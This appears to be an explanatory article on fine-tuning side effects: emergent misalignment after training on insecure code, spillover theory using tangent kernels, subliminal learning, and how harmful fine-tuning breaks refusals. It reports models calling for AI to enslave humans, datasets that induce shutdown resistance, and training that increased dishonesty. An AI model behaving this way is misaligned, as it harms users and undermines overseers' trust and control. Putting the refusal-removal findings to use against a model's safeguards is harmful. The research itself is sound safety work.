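# Whether staying close to the original weights prevents the side effects of fine-tuning

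## Side effects of fine-tuning and the idea of staying close to the original model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on a smaller, specific dataset. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a coding assistant or a customer-service agent. The data usually covers only the intended task, but the model's behaviour on other inputs often changes too.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a 2026 Nature paper by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, describes the best-known case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests. Each answer in the training data contained only code with a security hole, without any comment or warning. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. It also gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. Some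 called for AI to enslave humans, while others praised Nazi ideology or recommended illegal acts. A second model judged 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions to be misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained one control model on secure code and another on the same insecure code with an added line in which the user asks for it, for instance for teaching. Neither model showed comparable misalignment, so training on code does not explain the effect by itself, even when the code is insecure. They guess that the apparent intent matters, because unannounced security holes look like the work of an assistant that wants to harm its user.

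Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions behind the 20% figure were selected after the fact, and that the rate on the 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

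A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Large models have billions of them. The model takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next.

Training needs a number that says how badly the model is doing, and this number is the loss. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves all parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

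θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step on one batch of examples after another.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of a finished model, θ₀, instead of random numbers, and computes the loss only on the new examples. The model's answers to other inputs don't affect the loss. But the weights that produce insecure code also help answer questions about cooking or marriage, so changing them to fit the code examples can change those answers too.

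Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call such changes spillover in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. Here, spillover means any change in behaviour, harmful or not, that fine-tuning causes on off-target inputs, which are the inputs where behaviour was supposed to stay the same.

### Kinds of side effect

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. A model trained only on legal contracts for several thousand steps may get worse at arithmetic, because the training data has no arithmetic examples to counteract changes to the weights that arithmetic relies on. Rerunning the old tests after training can reveal the loss.

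Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests, even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 result by Rim and colleagues, in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their parameters on every input.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code. People easily confuse it with weakened refusals, so Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did what a malicious user wanted but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for them.

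Any fine-tuning may make a model less safe, so comparing a model trained on insecure code with the untouched original would mix this general effect with the effect of the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore train a twin of each model on secure code and count only the difference between the twins. One of their 240 test prompts is an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the friendship would end when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker would hunt the traitor at gunpoint when it had been trained on insecure code. These distinctions matter when judging a remedy, because a method that preserves old test scores may do nothing about misalignment, and a test for refusals would have missed most of what happened to GPT-4o.

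Some spillover fits none of these categories. In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported a case of what they called "weird generalization", in which fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names gave it a 19th-century persona. According to Awasthi and colleagues, its answers changed even on inputs unrelated to birds. Old bird names are harmless, and the model need not have lost any ability. One plausible explanation is that the data fitted two rules equally well, "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from the 19th century", and nothing in the training ruled out the broader one.

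Reading the training data is a poor way to predict these side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for sets of about 150 training examples that look ordinary but induce a specific unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They kept 6,575 of these datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read such datasets and pick the induced behaviour from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check picked a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets induce several of the eight behaviours.

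That search selected for surprise, so the 63% is weak evidence about the average fine-tuning dataset. Ye and colleagues also note that the induced behaviours often occur at modest rates and do not always reappear when they repeat the training. Still, they cite a case from Anthropic's system card in which a business-skills dataset used to train a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, increased dishonesty. The effect was discovered after deployment.

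### The case for staying close

Proximity-based mitigation covers any method that limits the side effects of fine-tuning by keeping the fine-tuned weights near the original weights. It doesn't require a list of the side effects, which makes it especially useful if nobody can write one in advance. The original model behaved acceptably on everything outside the task, so a model whose weights have barely changed should still do so.

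Two solid arguments support staying close to the original weights. The first is that a large model has many ways to learn the same task. If each of the 6,000 answers in the insecure-code dataset had 300 tokens (an assumed figure), a model with billions of weights would have 1.8 million targets to fit. In a linear model, fitting m targets with n parameters means solving m equations in n unknowns, and when n is much larger than m, the exact solutions fill a space of at least n − m dimensions. Some of these solutions presumably leave the rest of the model alone, and the one nearest the starting point seems the natural candidate. The second argument is that a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, so for any given set of test inputs there is some distance from the original weights within which no output changes by more than a chosen amount.

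Both arguments are correct, but they don't prove that staying close to the original weights prevents side effects. Many solutions exist, but the nearest one may not be harmless. Continuity ensures that small enough weight changes are safe, though the model may not be able to learn the task within that limit. Awasthi and colleagues dispute the intuition that staying close is enough, proving that under certain conditions even a small update must change the outputs on off-target inputs.

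Practitioners have four main ways of staying close:

- Distance penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values.
- Small learning rates shorten every gradient step, so that the same number of steps usually covers less ground.
- Early stopping ends the training before the model has fitted the new data as closely as it could.
- Methods with few trainable parameters freeze most of the network and train a small part of it or a small addition to it, as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does.

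Freezing most of the weights restricts the direction of a model's changes more than their size, since the few weights left trainable can still change a lot. But people also use it in the hope of preventing side effects, so it belongs with the other methods meant to keep a model close to the original.

### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

One meaning of "close" is a small parameter distance between the new and original weights. This distance is usually the Euclidean norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each parameter. If each of 8 billion parameters changes by 0.0001, the distance is about 8.9. Changing one parameter alone by 8.9 gives the same distance, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on the model.

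A large change in the weights can also leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, moves the weights, perhaps by a lot, but every output stays the same.

Distance in behaviour compares outputs directly. The usual measure for language models is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which says how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. If the original model gives probability p(y) to an output y, and the fine-tuned model gives it q(y), then

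KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The result is zero when the two models agree completely, and positive otherwise. Say the original model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned model does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the models in the opposite order it comes to about 0.51, so the order matters and a careful paper states it.

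KL divergence from the original model depends on the inputs used to measure it. It should be clearly above zero on the fine-tuning inputs, or the model has learned nothing new, and close to zero on off-target inputs. An average over both kinds of input hides this difference. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. A model that begins its answers with "Certainly" where the original began with "Sure" can have a sizeable KL divergence from it, even though the change is harmless.

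### Comparison at equal task learning

Setting the learning rate to zero prevents every side effect of fine-tuning, because the weights don't change, but the model also learns nothing. Any method that keeps the weights close to the original can approach this result if its constraint is strong enough. A drop in side effects alone is therefore not evidence that a method works.

An invented example shows the trap. The numbers are made up.

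| Method (invented data) | Task success | Off-target answers that changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning with a strong distance penalty | 45% | 6% |

The penalised model has 70% fewer side effects, but it has also learned only half as much, so the relevant comparison is with plain fine-tuning at the same 45% task success, for example at an earlier checkpoint. If plain fine-tuning had also spoiled 6% of the off-target answers at that point, the penalty achieved nothing more than less training would have. If it had spoiled 12%, the penalty halved the damage. Comparison at equal task learning means comparing the side effects of two methods only where both have learned the intended task equally well.

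Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice, such as unsafe answers to medical questions, and varied the learning rate, training duration, dataset size and other settings. They measured how often each resulting model gave unsafe advice in the trained domain and how often it did so in a domain absent from the training data, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They then applied the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, to both rates and plotted one against the other.

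The points fell close to a single straight line, which accounted for 97% of the variation across models and settings for medical and do-it-yourself questions. A remedy can either move a model down the line, so that it learns less and has less spillover, or put it on a flatter line, with less spillover for the same amount of learning. Changes in learning rate, weight decay (a standard penalty that shrinks the weights) and training duration mostly had the first effect. The choice of layers changed the slope, which was 0.37 when only the last three layers were updated and 0.63 when only the first three were. The models did not always share a line. When they were trained on extreme-sports advice and tested on medical questions, one had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

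The task in these experiments is giving bad advice, which no developer wants a model to learn, and the side effect is giving bad advice in another field. If a company instead teaches a model a useful task, such as summarising medical records, the side effects may track task performance much less closely.

The comparison also depends on how accurately the task score measures what the model has learned. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached its full score for insecure code by step 8 of 40, before any emergent misalignment appeared. By that score, the model had learned the task equally well at steps 8 and 40, so stopping early avoided the side effect without reducing how well the model learned the task. But the model may have kept learning something about insecure code after step 8 that the score was too coarse to show.

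## Why a small update can still change behaviour elsewhere

In a large model, changes too small to notice in any single weight can add up to a large change in an output. The Jacobian makes this precise. It is a matrix with one row for each output of the model and one column for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output rises when that weight goes up slightly. If J(x) is the Jacobian for the input x at the original weights θ₀, and Δ is the change in the weights, then for small changes

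f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x) Δ

In the earlier case, 8 billion weights each change by 0.0001. If every entry in one row of the Jacobian is 0.0001 or −0.0001 (the sizes are invented) and every weight moves in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 8 billion × 0.0001 × 0.0001, which is 80. If half of the weights move the other way, the contributions cancel and the output does not change. The parameter distance is 8.9 in both cases.

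### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so its Jacobian with respect to the weights is the input itself. Fine-tuning should raise the output by 1 on the only training example, x = (1, 0), and leave it unchanged on an off-target input, x′ = (0.6, 0.8).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the training output. The second coordinate of x is 0, so the second weight has no effect on that output and only the first weight changes. By the end of training, the weights have changed by (1, 0). This raises the output on x by 1, as intended, but it also raises the output on x′ by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

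Stopping early, lowering the learning rate and penalising distance from the original weights all reduce the spillover only by reducing what the model learns. Stopping halfway moves the weights by (0.5, 0), which raises the output on x by 0.5 and the output on x′ by 0.3. Both the edit and the spillover are halved, so their ratio is still 0.6. A smaller learning rate only takes more steps along the same line. Adding a distance penalty of (λ/2)‖Δ‖² to a loss of half the squared error makes the weight change settle at (1/(1+λ), 0). With λ = 1, this gives the same model as stopping halfway.

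Every update of the form (1, b) makes the full edit and changes the output on x′ by 0.6 + 0.8b, so the update (1, −0.75) makes the edit without changing that output. This harmless update has length 1.25, compared with 1 for the harmful update (1, 0), so it is farther from the original weights and a distance penalty pushes the model away from it. (The discussion of distance penalties considers whether such narrow solutions are also farther away in language models.) Plain gradient descent can't find the harmless update either, because the only training example contains no information about the second weight.

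The 0.6 comes from the choice of x′. If the off-target input had been (0, 1), gradient descent would not have changed its output, however far the weights moved.

### The tangent space and the lazy regime

With more examples, each gradient step is a weighted sum of the rows of their Jacobians. The tangent space is the set of all such sums. With m examples of k outputs each, it has at most mk dimensions, which may be far fewer than the model's n weights.

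The Jacobians of a linear model never change, so every step of gradient descent stays in the same tangent space. In a neural network, they depend on the weights, so the tangent space changes during training. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the Jacobians hardly change, and the model behaves almost linearly in its weights.

In the lazy regime, one formula covers both the edit and the spillover. After a gradient step on a training input x, the output on any other input x′ changes by approximately

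−η K(x′, x) g, where K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x. K is the neural tangent kernel, which for a model with a single output is the dot product of the two Jacobians. In the example, K(x′, x) is 0.6 and K(x, x) is 1, so the ratio is 0.6. The learning rate scales the changes on x and x′ equally, so it cancels out of the ratio.

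### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues extend this reasoning from the linear example to any differentiable model that stays in the lazy regime. They measure spillover as half the mean squared change in the model's outputs over off-target inputs:

Spill = ½ E‖f(x; θ̂) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

where θ̂ stands for the weights after fine-tuning and E for the average over off-target inputs.

Their measure of tangent-space overlap, γ, is the square root of the smallest mean squared change E‖J(x)v‖² that any weight change v of length 1 in the tangent space causes, to first order, in the outputs on off-target inputs. If γ is large, every direction available to gradient descent also changes the off-target outputs. The tangent space of the two-weight example is the line along (1, 0), and a unit step along it changes the output on x′ by 0.6, so γ = 0.6.

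They prove that, under the conditions below,

Spill ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / (ασ_max))²

The vector r₀ contains the errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, so its length measures how big an edit is needed to fit them. σ_max is the largest ratio of output change to weight change under the fine-tuning Jacobian. α scales the outputs and can be set to 1, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on the model. In the example, γ = 0.6 and everything else except c is 1, so the bound is 0.36c. The actual spillover loss is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

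The result requires squared loss and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The Jacobians must change smoothly near θ₀, and the fine-tuning Jacobian must have full row rank, so no output's row is a linear combination of the others. The initial error must be small enough relative to α and these smoothness and rank quantities that training can remove it without leaving the lazy regime.

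The proof has four steps:

1. The weights must move. Training removes the whole error r₀, and the Jacobian can amplify a weight change by at most about 2σ_max along the way, so the weights travel at least ‖r₀‖/(2ασ_max).
2. They move almost entirely inside the original tangent space. The part of the movement outside it grows with the square of the initial error, while the minimum distance in step 1 grows only in proportion to it. For a small enough error, the outside part is negligible.
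3. By the definition of γ, a movement of length d inside the tangent space changes the off-target outputs by at least γd (as a root mean square), to first order.
4. The model is not exactly linear, but the mean squared error of the linear approximation is at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3, where β measures how fast the off-target Jacobians change. For short movements this is too small to cancel the change from step 3.

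Researchers usually prove that training is lazy in order to show that it converges. Awasthi and colleagues use the same fact to argue that some side effects are unavoidable, because an update that can't leave the tangent space must also change the off-target outputs that the tangent space controls.

The bound applies to models with no remaining fine-tuning error, so it compares models that have learned the task equally well. A distance penalty leaves some error, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but a similar bound holds in a linear model. The penalty pulls the weights straight back along Δ, so Δ never leaves the tangent space. If the outputs on the fine-tuning examples have changed by a total of e, then ‖Δ‖ is at least e/σ_max, and the spillover loss is at least ½(γe/σ_max)². A stronger penalty can reduce this lower bound only by making e smaller. With several examples, it could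 still change how far the loss is above the lower bound.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network. Attention is how language models combine information from different positions in a text. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers each. They drew the inputs from two groups, A and B, each concentrated near its own 6-dimensional subspace, and controlled how many of the six directions the two subspaces shared.

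They first trained each model on 5,000 examples from both groups, labelled by a random "teacher" network. Then they shifted the labels of a few group A examples, fine-tuned the model on these, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 new group B examples. They averaged the results over 40 trials.

| Mean squared change on group B, 32 fine-tuning examples | No shared directions | All directions shared |
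|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention model | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The change grew about 60-fold in the linear model and 24-fold in the attention model. Between the two extremes, the change rose with the overlap that Awasthi and colleagues computed from the Jacobians before fine-tuning. The two-layer network behaved similarly. When the researchers fine-tuned the attention model on edited examples from both groups, it fitted both sets well, so group B was not simply hard to learn.

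The steady rise at intermediate overlaps is more informative than the right-hand column. In that column the groups share all six directions, so they have the same distribution, and a change on group B is just the edit generalising to new inputs of the kind it was trained on. A rough calculation, not in the paper, uses the label shift formula to put the shift's mean square at about 0.16. So the models applied almost the whole edit to group B, as they should for inputs from the same source.

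The experiments also differ from the theorem's conditions. Awasthi and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and these steps can leave the tangent space. They also used 32 examples whose inputs lie near 5 × 6 = 30 dimensions, whereas their analysis of the linear case requires far fewer examples than effective dimensions. The pattern seems to hold outside the proof's conditions, but the experiments don't test the size of the bound.

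#### The distance penalty

In a further experiment, the attention model was fine-tuned on 100 examples with an ℓ2 penalty, which penalises squared distance from the original weights. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues recorded the error on the edited group before and after fine-tuning, but they report no figures for the penalised runs, so it is unclear whether the penalised models learned the edit equally well. If they did, spillover persisted at equal task learning despite a smaller update. If they learned it less well, the penalty did even worse, because spillover was still large. The penalty did not prevent spillover in either case, but how much it reduced spillover per unit of learning is unknown.

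#### Distant inputs

Fine-tuning can have larger side effects on inputs farther from the training examples, although one might expect it to affect mainly inputs that resemble them. Awasthi and colleagues tested this by giving both groups the same mean but making the variance of group B up to 80 times larger (64 in the released code), which put its members farther from the fine-tuning examples on average. The spillover grew with the distance.

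In the linear model, scale alone explains this result. Multiplying an input by 3 multiplies its output by 3 both before and after fine-tuning, so the change in output is also three times as large, and the squared change is nine times as large. Dividing the spillover by the mean squared output removes its dependence on the variance. The inputs in group B also point in the same directions as those in group A, so they are just larger versions of familiar inputs. The effect of scale is harder to separate in the attention model, and the paper doesn't report spillover relative to output size.

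The experiment with shared directions is better evidence that distance between inputs doesn't explain the spillover. Groups A and B are both centred on zero and their inputs have the same typical length, so the average squared distance between a member of A and a member of B is the same however much the groups' directions overlap. Yet the spillover varied by a factor of up to 60.

### How far the theorem reaches

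The theorem requires training on squared error, which language models don't normally use, and the largest network Awasthi and colleagues study has a single attention layer. They offer their result as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and call for a more detailed study in real language models.

The bound also gets weaker as the fine-tuning set grows, as the paper acknowledges. Each new example can add directions to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction with the least effect on off-target inputs. A large γ makes spillover unavoidable, but spillover can still happen when γ is zero. Take a three-weight version of the earlier example, with training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the off-target input (0.6, 0.8, 0). A step along the third weight has no effect off target, so γ and the guaranteed minimum spillover are both 0, but learning the first example still changes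 the off-target output by 0.6.

A language model also has too many outputs for the theorem, which requires the number of examples times the number of outputs to be far below the number of weights. The paper does not calculate this product for a language model, but a rough estimate is easy. Even if each of the 6,000 answers in the insecure-code dataset had only 100 tokens, a third of the length assumed earlier, a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have 6,000 × 100 × 150,000 = 9 × 10¹⁰ outputs to fit. That is about 13 times the number of weights in a model with 7 × 10⁹ weights. The fine-tuning Jacobian then has more rows than columns and can't have full row rank, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

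This is the strictest way to count. The earlier estimate of 1.8 million targets counted only the probability of the correct token at each position, and by that count the weights far outnumber the targets. Most of the 150,000 probabilities at any position are close to zero and hardly contribute to the gradient, so the number of directions that matter is probably between the two counts. Small edits meet even the strict requirement, since twenty answers of 100 tokens each have 3 × 10⁸ outputs, about 4% of the number of weights. The theorem therefore applies better to correcting a few facts than to the experiments on emergent misalignment.

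A large lower bound isn't always bad, because some spillover is useful. If a company teaches a model the new name of a product, it wants the answers to change for rephrased questions and questions in other languages. Overlap with those inputs makes the edit useful. The theorem applies to any set of off-target inputs and doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

Of the standard ways of staying close, Awasthi and colleagues tested only the distance penalty. The others rest on argument, and the strength of the argument varies:

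- A small learning rate is one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem covers it directly.
- Early stopping leaves some error. The linear argument above covers it as well, because the update still lies in the tangent space.
- Training only part of the network, or a LoRA addition to it, changes which weights can move and with them the tangent space. The overlap could then be smaller or larger. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, prove that LoRA leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the full model trains lazily and the added matrices are large enough. In that case LoRA would not remove the overlap, but the result says nothing about very thin matrices.

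### Small steps in subliminal learning

A 2025 theorem by Cloud and colleagues concerns a different kind of spillover, and a small update is one of the conditions for it. They studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on teacher outputs that appear unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that prefers a certain animal can pass on that preference through data with every mention of the animal removed.

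The core of the argument is short. Student and teacher start from the same weights, and the teacher then takes one small gradient step, Δ_T, on its own task. The student takes one gradient step towards copying the teacher's outputs on some other inputs. With J for the Jacobian of the copied outputs and squared error as the loss, the student's step is

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so that Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

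The student's update therefore never points against the teacher's, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's update changed the copied outputs at all. Because the teacher's update reduced the loss on the teacher's task, a small enough student update that points partly the same way also reduces that loss.

The same thing happens in the two-weight model. Suppose learning the edit moved the teacher's weights by (1, 0), and the student is trained to copy the teacher's output only on x′ = (0.6, 0.8). The teacher's output there is 0.6 higher than the student's, so the student's first step is η × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or η(0.36, 0.48). This raises the student's output on x by 0.36η, although it has never trained on x. A smaller η shortens the step but doesn't change its direction.

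*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the teacher learns to classify digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The student sees only images of random noise and learns to copy extra outputs of the teacher that have no role in classification, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. Noise works better than structured images. Li and colleagues' explanation is that noise activates all parts of the network that the two kinds of output share, whereas the Jacobians of structured images can be nearly perpendicular to those of the digits. Here again, how similar two inputs look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one affects the other.

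The theorem covers only a first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee that a long training run stays aligned with the teacher's change once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured gradients over whole runs on MNIST. The student's gradient had a positive component along the gradient for digit classification on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only about 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The students still reached 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. A tiny overlap at each step can add up to a large effect if it keeps the same sign, so near-perpendicular gradients are weak evidence that a task is safe to train on.

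The theorem explains less in language models. The simple derivation covers plain gradient descent, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) finds that subliminal learning in language models depends on adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Under plain gradient descent, a few unusually large gradients outweigh the small, consistent signal. The need for shared starting weights is also in dispute. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between independently initialised models, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models (models without chat training) that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. Shared starting weights may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for the effect.

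### Whether fine-tuning of language models is lazy

Awasthi and colleagues' bound matters in practice only if language models stay roughly lazy during fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, with 16 or 64 examples per label. They phrased each task as a fill-in-the-blank question, which resembles the model's original training.

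A run counted as lazy if the linear approximation reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed similar before and after. Eight of the 14 tasks met both criteria consistently. The thresholds were chosen by hand, and reproducing half of the improvement is a lenient standard, so "lazy" here is a weaker condition than the theorem requires.

The failures fit the theory of Malladi and colleagues, who prove that training becomes lazy in very wide networks if the original model can already almost solve the task when given a suitable prompt. One task that failed was classifying types of question, where the prompt was only a colon and gave the model little indication of what to do. The linear approach could solve news classification, but the learning rate that gave the best results with Adam took the model out of the lazy regime. So whether training is lazy depends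 on the training settings as well as on the model and the task.

Results for larger models also suggest that fine-tuning is often nearly lazy. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel changes in size during the fine-tuning of large language models but keeps almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. Direction matters more than size for spillover, because doubling the kernel doubles both the edit and the spillover. But a few large entries can dominate the cosine similarity, so smaller entries that link the task to off-target inputs could still change considerably.

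*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. It reports that the linear approximation often described the resulting models well and that their internal representations changed very little. It also cites recent evidence that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is also nearly lazy. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to produce emergent misalignment, so the lazy picture may roughly hold for their experiments too.

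Nguyen and colleagues also link laziness to limited learning. In their experiments, training improved performance mainly on problems the model already handled well. Harder problems needed prolonged training, which moved the model away from its original representations and made it forget how to solve easier ones. For such tasks, staying close may preserve old abilities but prevent the model from learning the new one.

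The remedies themselves affect how lazy training is. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove an upper bound on how far a model can move under a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, and use it to bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. They then varied the strength of the penalty, λ, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the results were:

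| Penalty strength λ | Parameter distance | KL divergence between the model and its linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

At λ = 10 the distance was 7.5 times smaller than without a penalty, and the accuracy was almost the same, although Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did not measure off-target behaviour. The divergence from the linear approximation fell much less, from 0.540 to 0.433, so even the penalised model was far from linear. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence fell from 0.210 to 0.138 at the same λ. To the extent that a distance penalty makes training more linear, it moves a model towards the conditions under which Awasthi and colleagues prove that overlap necessarily causes spillover.

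## Updates of equal size in different directions

In the two-weight example, the harmless update was longer than the harmful one. Whether direction matters as much in a language model has to be measured. An update in a random direction is a useful baseline.

### The random baseline

Suppose that a model's refusals depend only on how far its weights move within some fixed subspace of d dimensions, out of n in total. Rotate the coordinate axes so that the first d of them span this subspace. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any rotated axes, so each of the n coordinates of a random update Δ holds, on average, the same share of its squared length, which is 1/n. The first d coordinates together hold

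E( ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖² ) = d/n

where P projects an update onto the subspace. For d = 100 and n = 7 billion, the share is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Length is the square root of squared length, so a random update moves the model inside the subspace by only 0.012% of the update's length. An update of the same length that lies entirely inside the subspace moves it about 8,400 times as far.

If this picture is right, a model should keep refusing under random noise thousands of times larger than a targeted update that makes it comply. But the picture assumes that the other directions have no effect. If every direction has some effect, a random update does roughly average damage, and the gap between that and the most damage a chosen update can do is large only if a few directions are much more sensitive than the rest. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the loss of refusals as a product of how sensitive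 the leading directions are and how far the update projects onto them.

### Random noise and the safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added Gaussian noise to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. They scaled the noise in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. They gave each noisy model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase. Up to a certain noise level, within a region they called the "safety basin", the models refused about as often as before. Beyond that level, the refusal rate fell abruptly. Peng and colleagues describe the models as completely broken once the noise was more than half as long as the weights.

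By contrast, after five passes of fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. Vicuna's compliance rate rose from 2.5% to 89.2%.

The contrast fits the random baseline, but Peng and colleagues did not match the lengths of the noise and fine-tuning updates. They measured noise relative to the weights, and fine-tuning relative to its own final distance from the original weights. Five passes over 10 examples allow few gradient steps, so the harmful update was probably much shorter than the noise the models withstood, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The 10 examples also taught compliance with harmful requests, so the 85.2% measures learning of the trained task rather than a side effect.

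Peng and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model stays safe as long as it stays inside the safety basin. This is hard to use as a rule because the basin's width along the direction of training can't be inferred from its width along random directions. They note that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin, but also only for random directions. To find the basin's edge along a fine-tuning direction, a developer has to move the weights in that direction and test where refusals fail.

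One of the runs suggests that the data matter more than the amount of training. LLaMA2 complied with only 0.2% of harmful requests after training on 100 safe examples mixed with 100 harmful ones, for ten passes instead of five. Because this run used more data and more passes, the model is unlikely to have stayed safe simply because its weights moved less.

### Equal lengths in chosen directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did compare updates of equal length. They moved Qwen2.5-7B, another chat model, away from its original weights along straight lines in five kinds of direction, all scaled to the same length:

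- Gaussian noise.
- A worst-case direction, which they found by gradient ascent on the damage to the model's abilities.
- The difference between the model and Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version that its developers had fine-tuned themselves on data similar to the original training data.
- The update from one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.
- The update from ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data.

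When random noise was added to the weights, the maths and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight, which for 7 billion weights is an update of length 125. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.86 over the same range, then to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Along the worst-case direction, the model had already lost every ability at the smallest distance tested.

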